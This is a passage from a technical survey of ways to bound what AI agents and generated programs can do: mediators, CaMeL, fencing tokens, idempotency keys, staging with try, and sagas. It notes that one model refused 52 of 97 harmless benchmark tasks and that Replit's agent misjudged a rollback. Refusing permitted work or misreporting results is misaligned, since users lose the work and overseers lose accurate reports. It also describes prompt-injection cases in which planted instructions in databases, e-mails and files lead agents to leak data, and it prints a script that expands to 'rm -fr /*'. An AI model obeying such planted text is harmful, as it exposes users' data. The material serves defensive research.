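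The comparison works only if the request reaches the mediator without going through the program. If customers send complaints as free text and the program extracts the order numbers, the mediator can only compare the program's answer with itself. The shop could instead have customers log in, choose one of their own orders on a form and enter an amount. The form goes to the mediator, which passes it to the program. In a notation modeled on Hu and colleagues', the specification could read:

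```text
operation REFUND(req)             -- the customer's form
observe  record[req.order], paid[req.order], orders_today
require  record.days_late > 7
         req.order in orders_today, or fewer than 40 in orders_today
permit   order   = req.order      -- fixed by the form
         account = record.payer   -- fixed by the order record
         amount from 0.01 EUR     -- the program's choice
           to min(req.amount, min(record.price, 50 EUR) - paid)
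outcome  paid     -> add amount to paid, close req
         declined -> close req, nothing paid
         unknown  -> hold req until the payment company confirms
```

In one example, a €60 order arrived ten days late, the shop has already refunded €30, and the customer asks for €40. The program can propose any refund up to min(40, 50 − 30) = €20, or none. The specification has to list every possible result, so it includes an `unknown` outcome for dropped connections.

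*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) is a working system with some of these features. It stores the records that a customer service agent looks up and checks the agent's proposed changes against them. For a shop, the fixed checks include whether an order belongs to the customer, whether it has arrived and whether a refund goes to a payment method on record. If a proposal fails, the system either reports the broken rule to the model or refuses the action. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 checks by hand: 12 for retail, 10 for an airline and 6 for a telecom company.

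| Model | Retail tasks completed, before | Retail, with LedgerAgent | Telecom tasks completed, before | Telecom, with LedgerAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 70.6% | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.0% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% | 58.1% | 81.8% | 74.8% |

The retail results suggest that checks can help an agent finish its work, since the agent can use a refusal to work out what to correct. They don't show how much the checks contributed, because LedgerAgent also puts the stored records into the model's prompt. In a fourth domain, telehealth, it had no checks, and completion still rose for all three models. The telecom results got worse, perhaps because customers in those tasks can change the shared records after the agent has read them. The retail checks Uddin and colleagues describe would also allow a refund on the wrong order if it belonged to the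 same customer.

A shop that accepts free text can still stop the model from inventing order numbers. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), the model never writes the values in a call. It points to a place in the conversation or in an earlier result, and fixed code copies the value from there. But if a complaint mentions two orders, the model can point to the wrong one. The system checks this only after the call, too late to prevent the payment.

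Sometimes the mediator has several genuine requests and can't yet tell which is current. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients and one alternative for each payment, but allows at most one change. The payer then redirects the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the settlement service can confirm the change.

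An attacker who controls the agent could send the 12 units to the old recipient and redirect one of the 4-unit payments, so 16 units would go to the wrong recipients even though every payment has a valid signature. No rule can prevent this without also blocking a legitimate plan, because the payer would have wanted exactly these payments if they had chosen to redirect that 4-unit payment instead. A limit of one redirected payment keeps the loss at 16 units. A cap on the redirected amount would have to allow 12 units, so the attacker could redirect all three 4-unit payments and misdirect 24 units in total. If the service could confirm the current plan before the deadline, the loss would be zero.

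### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates deciding from acting in agents that read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but not the untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function uses this record to allow or refuse the call.

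For the refund program, the plan might be:

```python
complaint = read_complaint(request_id)
reason = ask_quarantined_model("Why a refund?", complaint, Reason)
if reason == "late":
    request_refund(order_id, amount)
```

The identifiers and the amount come from the customer's form. If the complaint says that the shop has approved refunds on all the customer's orders, that claim has no effect, because the plan contains only one refund. But the customer can still write something that makes the quarantined model return "late". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the paths already in the plan.

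The plan determines how much an attacker gains from this. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could use any tool.

CaMeL relies on the planning model more than Hu and colleagues' design relies on the driver. A hostile planning model can write a harmful plan without reading any untrusted text, and only the policies can block it. The refund mediator would compare each payment with the customer's request no matter which model wrote the plan.

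### CaMeL between agents

Agents in a distributed system often pass work to one another, and CaMeL can then fail to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as coming from its user and added the planted e-mail to its plan.

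In multi-CaMeL, a design by Peters-Gill and colleagues, agents send each other instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's plan can use the data, but the model that writes the plan never receives it.

Both versions were tested on the 97 harmless tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, with the tools divided among several agents. Each model and setup was also tested on 949 combinations of a task and an attack, and Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack.

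| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

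Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so with CaMeL it completed fewer tasks for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for a particular model might still succeed.

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognized a security benchmark. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. (The 52 presumably include tasks that it refused in only some setups, since it completed 67 of the 97 without CaMeL.)

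Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an order split into two parcels can look up the second one, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its plan already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to handle this better. The evidence is mixed. On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 points and Claude Fable 5's by about 21, compared with a smaller drop for GPT-4.1. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a similar design for agents that operate a computer through its screen retained at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models.

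These multi-agent tests ran without any policies on data. Garby and colleagues measured how adding policies affects task completion, using 16 banking tasks with three runs each. GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs with CaMeL's policies off and 18 with them on. MiMo-v2.5's completed runs fell from 34 to 18. With so few tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain. With the policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

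*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or passed on before the work ends, a rule that no single call violates. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The shop could use the same method to require that every path through the refund plan ends in a refund or a written refusal. The check can't guarantee that the calls will succeed,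 and it rejects some safe plans because it approximates loops.

### Objections to mediation

To check a program's actions, a mediator may have to do much of that program's work. Checking a disk command takes little information, but a mediator for whole file operations has to keep the entire folder structure and a hash of every file. The advantage of Hu and colleagues' design is that nobody has to check the mediator again when a model rewrites the driver. They don't claim that their trusted base is smaller than the one a proof would need. OpenSSH's monitor has about 900 lines of its own, but it depends on thousands of lines of privileged code for cryptography and logins.

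The refund mediator can check a late delivery by comparing two dates. If customers can also claim refunds for damaged goods, someone has to judge their photographs. If the mediator used a language model for this, an attacker could try to fool that model too. The owner could leave the judgment to the program and have the mediator check only the order and the amount, but a wrong judgment could still cost up to €50 per order.

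The mediator also enforces mistakes in its specification. If the owner writes `days_late > 7`, but the delivery company's software counts days from the order date, the mediator will approve a refund for a parcel that arrives on time after eight days.

Collecting more examples may not reveal such a mistake. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) proves that the number of tests needed to identify a program can depend heavily on its internal structure. In one construction, 10 tests are enough for one structure, while another needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. Someone who lets a model choose the structure can't know in advance how many tests to write. This result applies to tests that select a program. A mediator's specification limits every effect directly, so the shop owner can review its few lines without knowing how the refund program works. But an owner who derives those lines from past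 refunds still can't tell whether the examples cover every case.

Hu and colleagues want the mediator to stop if an outcome isn't in the specification. *Soteria* (2026) does something similar for agents that follow a verified plan. It blocks a call that would skip a step, tells the model which actions are available, and halts if the result of a call violates the plan's contract. Stopping prevents further damage but can't reverse the call that produced the unexpected result.

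Finally, the program can always choose the worst action the specification permits, or do nothing. The mediator makes it harder for a hostile refund program to pay its forty accomplices, because each one needs a refund request for an order that really arrived more than a week late. But if a hundred customers have valid claims on the same day, the program can still process the accomplices' claims first and use up the daily limit. It can also ignore every claim, and the mediator will have nothing to refuse. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, budgets or a fallback for such cases. If the program hasn't handled a request within a day, for example, the shop could send it to an employee.

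## Keeping several permitted programs from interfering with one another

Suppose the shop runs two refund programs, one for late deliveries and one for damaged goods, and has no mediator that ties each payment to a single customer request. A customer writes that a €60 order arrived ten days late with a scratched lid, and asks for €20 back. Both programs read the complaint, find it valid and refund €20, so the customer receives €40. Each program has stayed within its grant, and the total is below the €50 limit.

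The payment company may not notice either. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a merchant can refund part of a charge several times, and Stripe returns an error only when a request exceeds the amount left on the charge. Stripe would reject a second full refund of the same order, but not a second €20 refund on a €60 order.

The €50 limit itself can fail if the programs share a record of past refunds and each does its own arithmetic:

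| Step | Lateness program | Damage program | Recorded total | Really paid |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Reads €0 | | €0 | €0 |
| 2 | | Reads €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 3 | Pays €30, records €30 | | €30 | €30 |
| 4 | | Pays €30, records €30 | €30 | €60 |

Both programs correctly checked that 0 + 30 ≤ 50. The record now shows €30, so either could pay another €20, bringing the real total to €80. Database engineers call this a lost update. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four AI agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time. The storage kept whatever arrived last, so some of the agents' work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

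### Ways to keep writes apart

Let Wᵢ be everything program i may change and Rᵢ everything it may read. An operator can require that

Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅ for every two programs i and j.

Manifests list writable outputs, so a tool can check that two programs' outputs don't overlap before either program starts, much as Singularity's installer did for hardware ports. But separate outputs do not always prevent interference. Suppose a customer may have a refund or a replacement, but not both. One program writes only refunds and another writes only shipments. If each checks the other's records before either has written anything, both go ahead and the customer gets both. To prevent this, the operator must also require that no program writes anything another reads (Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j), so that no program's decision depends on something another may be changing.

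*CoAgent* (2026) objects that an agent often works out its plan as it goes, so nobody knows its write set in advance. The usual alternatives also have drawbacks. Running one agent at a time is slow. Giving each agent its own copy of the data and merging the copies later still allows some conflicts, and it doesn't suit an agent that has to change a live system to see what happens.

Another remedy is to give each piece of state one owner. If only the refund service can change an order's total, and it reads, checks and updates that total as one uninterrupted step, the €80 case can't occur. But the service would still pay two €20 refunds for the same complaint.

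With a version check, several programs can write to the same record. The record has a version number, and each write includes the number the program last read. The storage accepts the write only if that number is still current. In an example from a Kubernetes forum discussion, *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, two programs read version X of a record and both try to update it. Only one update succeeds, and the other program has to start again from the new version.

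When a conflict forces a restart, ordinary software loses little, but an AI agent may lose minutes of work. *Position* (2026) lists slow responses among the reasons database methods need adapting for agents. The agent also can't just resend its write with a new version number because, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out, a conflict invalidates every decision the agent based on the old data.

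A version check on the shop's record doesn't cover the payment company's ledger, so the program should first record "€20 pending" with a version check, and pay only if that write succeeds. If it pays first, the version check may reveal a conflict only after the money has gone.

### A writer that resumes after its lease has expired

A program can also lock a record while it works. If the program crashes, an ordinary lock could stay in place forever, so distributed systems use leases, which are locks that expire. Unfortunately, a program can hold an expired lease without knowing it. Kleppmann (2016) describes the problem and a remedy, which work like this for the refund programs:

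1. The lateness program gets a 30-second lease on order 8812, along with the number 33.
2. Its machine pauses for a minute, perhaps to reclaim unused memory.
3. The lease expires, and the damage program gets a new one with the number 34.
4. The damage program updates the order. The storage accepts the update and remembers 34.
5. The lateness program resumes. As far as it can tell, no time has passed, so it sends its own update with the number 33.
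6. The storage refuses the update, because 33 is lower than 34.

The number is called a fencing token. If t_max is the highest token the storage has seen for a record, it accepts a request with token t only if

t ≥ t_max.

The storage has to do the checking. If the lateness program checks its own lease just before writing, the pause can still come between the check and the write, or the network can deliver the write late. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds. The new leaseholder should present its token when it reads the record as well as when it writes. Otherwise, an old update could still arrive between the damage program's read and its first write, and the damage program would overwrite it without having seen it.

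Many locking tools leave this protection to their users. Kubernetes has a library that lets several copies of a program choose a leader, but its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *leaderelection* (2024), warns that the library doesn't guarantee that only one copy acts as leader. Kleppmann criticized Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis database, partly because it doesn't produce fencing tokens. Redlock's designer published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusions.

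### Recognizing a repeated request

Fencing tokens put writes in order but don't identify duplicates. If both refund programs get the lease in turn, the storage can accept both refunds. An idempotency key lets a service recognize a request it has already handled. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, describes how a service can handle repeated requests safely. The client attaches a unique key to its request. If the same request arrives again with that key, the service returns the earlier result without repeating the operation, or reports a conflict if it is still working on the original. If the key arrives with different contents, the service returns an error. If the connection drops before the answer arrives, the refund program can send its €50 request again with the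 same key, and the customer receives €50 only once.

Idempotency keys don't automatically solve the problem of two programs. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests random keys, and two programs that each pick a random key will send two different ones. The key should instead come from the customer's request. If the refund service holds a secret K, it can compute

key = HMAC(K, "refund", order number, complaint number).

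Both programs' requests then lead to the same key and one payment. If the programs ask for different amounts, the payment company returns an error, and a person can decide which amount is right. This works only if the shop gives each complaint one number, however many programs read it.

This protection can fail if the two refund programs have separate accounts with the payment company. Jena and Dalal advise services to look up each key together with the client's identity, so that nobody can retrieve another client's results by guessing a key. A payment company that does this could pay twice for the same key if it came from two accounts. The protection can also expire, because Stripe may delete keys from the first version of its interface after 24 hours and then treats a repeated request as new. The refund service therefore needs its own lasting record of the complaints it has paid.

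### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Kubernetes applies write ownership to individual fields of a shared object, through a feature called server-side apply. Suppose the shop's owner and the refund program both edit the `refund-settings` file. The owner sets the refund limit, and the program sets the text of the message to customers. Kubernetes keeps a record of this with the file, shortened here:

```yaml
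managedFields:
- manager: shop-owner
  operation: Apply
  fieldsV1: {"f:data": {"f:limit": {}}}
- manager: refund-handler
  operation: Apply
  fieldsV1: {"f:data": {"f:message": {}}}
```

If the program now applies a version of the file with a limit of €100, Kubernetes refuses the request and reports that `limit` conflicts with the manager `shop-owner`. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the program has three ways to respond:

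- It can leave `limit` out of its request. The owner's value stays.
- It can change its own value to €50. The program and the owner then share the field, and a later change by either causes a conflict.
- It can repeat the request with the `force` option. The limit becomes €100, and Kubernetes removes the owner's claim to the field.

After a forced write, the owner gets a conflict the next time they apply €50. Until then, nothing alerts them.

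Field ownership works well between programs that cooperate. In an example from Strimzi (2026), whose software runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, the Strimzi program manages one annotation on a network service while someone else adds another. However, a developer writing for Kubernetes (2022) found that the standard command-line tool can force either all conflicting fields or none, while a program that calls Kubernetes directly can choose which fields to send.

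None of this stops a hostile program. It can use `force` or send an ordinary update, which ownership conflicts never block. It also chooses its own manager name. Kubernetes roles cover whole objects, so a role that lets the program change `message` lets it change `limit` too. To protect the limit, the owner should move it to a separate object that the program has no right to change.

### Stating a configuration and applying it

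Much of Kubernetes depends on a division between stating what should exist and making it so. For example, a user specifies in a configuration that three copies of a web server should run. A controller, a program that runs continuously, counts the copies and starts or stops some until there are three. If a copy stops because its machine fails, the controller starts another without a new instruction.

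In *Intermediate Representations for the Datacenter Computer*, Benetopoulos argues for a similar division in distributed programs generally. In Temporal, for example, a programmer writes the steps of a job, and the platform runs them to completion despite failures. The programmer doesn't have to write the error-prone code that coordinates machines.

A generated program should state the desired configuration, and fixed, reviewed code should be the controller. A statement is data, so a fixed component can compare it with the grant before anything happens. Repeating it is also harmless. The refund programs could state the total T(o) that a customer should receive for order o, and one controller could pay

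max(0, T(o) − r(o)),

where r(o) is what the shop has already paid. If both programs state €20, the controller pays €20 and then nothing. But if the customer is owed €20 for lateness and another €15 for damage, somebody has to add the two claims. Two programs that each overwrite the total can't do it.

Generated code is riskier as a controller, because a controller needs lasting rights over everything it manages and acts whenever the system changes, usually without anyone watching. The Kubernetes documentation advises controllers to overwrite conflicting changes to the objects they manage, because they may have no way to resolve the conflicts. A faulty controller that set the refund limit to €500 would therefore set it again each time the owner corrected it.

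Statements still need limits, because a correct controller will shut down the shop if a generated program sets the desired number of web server copies to zero. The grant might therefore allow only values from 2 to 10. Reasonable statements can also conflict. When a user turns on automatic scaling, the user's configuration and the autoscaler both set the number of copies. If the user deletes the setting from their configuration before the autoscaler has claimed the field, Kubernetes resets the number of copies to its default of one. The Kubernetes documentation recommends keeping the setting until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has taken over.

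### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS used this division to manage the internet addresses of its database service, DynamoDB, and still had a serious outage in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a component called the DNS Planner decides which servers should receive DynamoDB's traffic and writes successive, numbered plans. Three copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. The copies run independently in separate data center zones so that updates continue if one fails.

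On October 19, shortly before midnight Pacific time, two Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 10 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied. It then starts updating a list of DynamoDB addresses, but runs into unusual delays and has to keep retrying.
2. The Planner writes many more plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 20 and quickly applies it to every address.
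4. Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than plan 20.
5. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 20 with plan 10. It doesn't repeat the check from step 1, which is now out of date.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 10. All the numeric addresses behind DynamoDB's main name disappear.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the records by hand. For nearly three hours, customers could not make new connections to DynamoDB through its main address in the region. Other services took until the following afternoon to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, needs DynamoDB to maintain the leases it keeps on its physical servers, and many of these expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and engineers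 had to limit new work and restart machines.

A permission check would have approved every step, because the Enactors were supposed to change DNS records and the clean-up was supposed to delete old plans. Each DNS update was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their plans at one address but didn't stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. The weakness was the same as in Kleppmann's example, where a writer checks its lease and then pauses before writing.

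A fencing rule could have prevented it. If p is the number of the plan being applied and p_current the number of the plan in place, each update should go through only if

p > p_current,

with the comparison made inside the same transaction as the write. Plan 10 would then have failed in step 5. As a second safeguard, the clean-up could refuse to delete any plan still in use. A single Enactor would also have avoided the race, but AWS would have lost the protection of having three. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. Its account doesn't describe the fix.

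### Manifests that are safe only separately

Programs can also do harm together without writing to the same resource. Suppose one program may read customer records but has no network access, and another may use the network but not read those records. Each manifest looks safe on its own, but if the first program can put a file where the second will find it, the second can send customer data out over the network.

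A simple check looks for forbidden combinations of rights in every pair of manifests:

```python
forbidden = [{"read_secrets", "send_data"},
             {"receive_network", "run_commands"}]

for a, b in combinations(programs, 2):
    for f in forbidden:
        if f <= a.rights | b.rights:    # together they have all of f
            if not (f <= a.rights or f <= b.rights):
                report(a, b, f)         # neither has all of f alone
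```

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, ran a check of this kind on skills, the extensions for AI agents that SkillFortify examines one at a time. Of 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub, 651 had no forbidden combination on their own. The check flagged 47,075 (22%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills. A person reviewed 200 of the warnings and judged about 18% of them, after weighting, to describe a real risk. This figure is uncertain because there was only one reviewer, who had already seen two language models' verdicts.

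Most of the false alarms arose because the check detects rights crudely, by searching for telltale words and code. But even accurate manifests would produce some, because two programs can have a dangerous combination of rights and no way to pass data to each other. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks whether the agent can see one skill's output and supply it as another's input. On 1,062 popular skills, matching by risk labels alone gave 829,462 connections. The paper's tool, KnotScryer, reduced these to 13 candidate chains, each of which worked as an attack on at least one of three agent systems.

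In one demonstration, an agent had one skill for reading e-mail and another for sending it. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and do whatever was needed. The attacker had planted a message requesting the audit e-mails, and the agent sent the attacker the contract amounts from those e-mails. The attacker had to know which skills the user had installed, because the planted message named the sending skill.

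KnotScryer's short list is easier to review, but it probably omits many working attacks. Li and colleagues also tested 500 randomly chosen connections from the label matching, and 204 of them worked as attacks on one of the agent systems. If the sample is typical, about 338,000 of the 829,462 connections would work on that system. An operator who separated only the skills in the 13 chains would leave most of those attacks possible.

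Pairwise checks also miss dangers that need three programs. To install malicious software, an attacker might need one program to download a file, another to save it and a third to run it, and no two of these programs have all three rights between them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proved more generally that individually safe sets of capabilities can reach a forbidden result when combined. The proof needs only one rule that requires two capabilities at once.

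In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents update their own memory, instructions and tools, and looked for updates that were safe alone but unsafe together. They found 43 unsafe pairs. Of the 716 triples that qualified for the test, 18 were unsafe even though every single update and every pair in them had been safe. Fifteen of those 18 came from one benchmark.

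Testing every combination soon becomes impractical:

| Programs | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,083 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 10³⁰ |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 | About 10¹⁹⁶ |

An operator can avoid the counting by pooling the rights of all programs and checking the pool once. Wang and colleagues propose running this check when a user installs a new skill, and it takes less than a millisecond. It catches forbidden combinations spread across three or more programs, but on a machine with many programs the pool soon contains every forbidden combination. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 70.5% of skills could send data over the network and 45.6% could read files.

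For leaks, the operator can follow the data instead. Draw an arrow from program i to program j if

Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅,

meaning that i can write something j can read. Then look for a path from any program that reads secrets to any program that can send data. A computer can search all the paths by following each arrow once, and 100 programs have at most 9,900 arrows. The search finds leaks through any number of intermediate programs, and it shows which shared folder or service to remove.

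The arrows leave out any connection that the manifests don't list. If one agent uses all the programs, it can read one program's output and type it into another, so there should be an arrow from every program to every other. To prevent this, the shop would have to use two agents, one that reads customer records and one that sends messages, and let only approved fields pass between them.

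## Holding back, undoing and capping permitted effects

A refund program can stay within its grant, avoid interfering with other programs and still pay the wrong customer. Permission checks don't prevent this, because the operator has permitted such payments. The operator can still limit the damage by holding a payment until someone has checked it, reversing it afterward, or capping how much the program can pay before anyone notices a mistake.

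### Three kinds of effect

An effect is reversible if the operator can restore the exact earlier state before anyone else has used the changed state. To test this, the operator can run the action and then its undo on a copy of the state, and compare the result with the original.

An effect is compensable if a later action can offset it, although a trace remains. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, give the example of a bank transfer. The bank can send the money back, perhaps for a fee, but the account's history then shows two transfers instead of none. Whether an effect is compensable depends on whether an offsetting action exists, what it costs and whether anyone can refuse it. An effect that can be neither undone nor compensated is irreversible.

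| | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Overwriting a file after saving a copy | Publishing a wrong price list, then a corrected one | Deleting the only copy |
| Databases | A change in a transaction that is still open | A completed order, which a second entry cancels | Deleting the records and every backup |
| Payments | An instruction still waiting on the shop's server | A transfer that the recipient's bank will return | Money that the recipient has withdrawn and won't repay |
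| Messages | A message still in the outgoing queue | A wrong delivery date, followed by a correction | A password sent to a stranger |

The same action can belong in different columns at different times. A refund to an honest customer is compensable, while one to an accomplice is probably irreversible. The operator can't tell them apart in advance, so planning for the worse case is safest. The program also shouldn't classify its own effects, because it can be as wrong as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

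### Running a program against a copy

Staging means running a program against a copy, showing the operator what changed, and then applying or discarding the changes. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a Linux command called `try` that does this for files. (In an earlier draft, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, the team used the name `ef` to keep peer review anonymous.)

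One of their examples is a script from a language model that should empty the folder it is stored in:

```sh
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The part inside `$(...)` should produce the folder's name. But if the user runs the script with `sh delete.sh`, the shell tries to enter a folder called `delete.sh`, which doesn't exist. That part then produces nothing, and the command becomes `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. If the user runs `try sh delete.sh` instead, they see a list that starts with `/home` and `/etc` and can discard the changes.

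The command works in four steps:

1. `try` creates an empty folder and uses a Linux feature called OverlayFS to lay it over the real files. The program sees the two layers as one file system.
2. When the program reads a file it hasn't changed, it gets the real one. When it changes a file, Linux stores the new version in the upper folder. When it deletes a file, Linux puts a marker there that hides the real one.
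3. After the program ends, `try` lists what the upper folder contains.
4. The user applies all the changes, some of them or none.

A second command can also run on top of the first one's unapplied changes, so the user can try a whole sequence of commands before accepting any of their changes.

The team tested `try` on 25 programs, five for each of five uses. Whenever they applied all the changes, the files ended up the same as after an ordinary run.

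| Use | Running time compared with an ordinary run | Times faster than Docker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1–1.9× | 1.3–225.7 |
| Finding which commands depend on one another | 1.0–1.7× | 1.1–18.7 |
| Outside code that runs when a programmer saves a version | 1.0–1.3× | 1.4–4.2 |
| Previewing a command's changes | 4.9–82.6× (compared with the command's own preview) | 1.2–3.2 |
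| Learning which files a command reads and writes | 1.7–8.3× | 1.6–2.2 |

Lamprou and colleagues give an overall range of 1.0 to 8.3, excluding previews. The average preview took only 0.26 seconds with `try`, though the ratios are high because a command's own preview took 0.03. `try` takes longer because it does the work and discards the result, whereas the command's own preview skips the work. The comparison with Docker includes the time spent copying files into a container and back out. The extreme figure of 225.7 comes from a search through a million files, which `try` can leave in place.

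In the tests of outside code, a hidden instruction was meant to copy the machine's list of user accounts into a project's public description. The copy failed because the team had configured `try` to hide that list.

Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, and a hostile program that detects it may be able to evade it. Network requests go out as usual unless the user turns the network off. Applying only some changes can leave an inconsistent result, such as a new file whose folder the user rejected. Because `try` replaces the real file with the program's version, it could overwrite an edit that someone else made in the meantime.

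### When another machine has already acted

Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that processes an order. As long as only the bookshop's own computers are involved, it can restore their earlier state. Once it has arranged delivery with a shipping company, it can still restore only its own computers. If it did, its records would show no order while the parcel was on its way.

The refund program could cause the same problem under `try` with the network on. Suppose it requests a €20 refund, writes a log entry and damages a settings file. The operator sees the damaged file and discards all the changes. This rollback removes the log entry but doesn't reverse the refund, so the program may pay the customer again on its next run unless the refund service recognizes the repeated request by its idempotency key.

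Later actions can also depend on the one the operator wants to reverse. In another of Colombo and Pace's examples, one transfer puts €100 into account A and a second moves €90 from A to B. If A held less than €90 before the first transfer, it couldn't have covered the second without it. Undoing one payment may therefore require undoing others, including some at companies unaware of the original program.

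The operator could hold every outgoing message until the program ends, but a program that needs a reply before then would get stuck, as it would with an edit automaton.

### A saga with a failed compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a structure for long jobs called a saga. It divides a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensation Cᵢ. If the job has to stop after j steps, the system runs

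T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other programs can see it and act on it before the saga ends.

Suppose a customer reports a cracked lamp and attaches a photograph. The shop's program reserves a new lamp, pays the customer €20 in compensation and books a courier to collect the old one. An employee then notices that the photograph came from someone else's complaint and cancels the exchange.

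| Action | Outcome | New lamp | Customer has received | Courier |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| T₁: reserve a new lamp | Succeeds | Reserved | €0 | None |
| T₂: pay €20 | Succeeds | Reserved | €20 | None |
| T₃: book a courier | Succeeds | Reserved | €20 | Booked |
| C₃: cancel the courier | Succeeds | Reserved | €20 | Canceled |
| C₂: take back €20 | Fails; the customer has closed the card | Reserved | €20 | Canceled |
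| C₁: release the lamp | Succeeds | Available | €20 | Canceled |

The system can run C₁ anyway, because it doesn't depend on C₂. The saga still ends neither completed nor undone, and the shop is €20 short. According to arc42's *Saga Pattern*, the coordinating program should retry a failed compensation and alert an operator if it keeps failing. A charge that seems to have timed out may also go through after the system has refunded it.

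The shop could have avoided the loss by paying last, after the employee had checked the photograph. arc42 recommends putting an irreversible step at the point after which the saga only moves forward, or making it a step the system can retry until it succeeds.

### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to actions generated by language models. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it, so the model should act first and a person should check afterward. This requires a way to undo the action or, where none exists, "damage confinement", a limit on the worst outcome. They accept that checking the process first may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

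When a model calls a web service, GoEX looks in a table for an action that reverses the call. If the table has none, the model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once" for each kind of call. Even one mistake may be unacceptable if the call deletes a company's live database, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the calls it lists.

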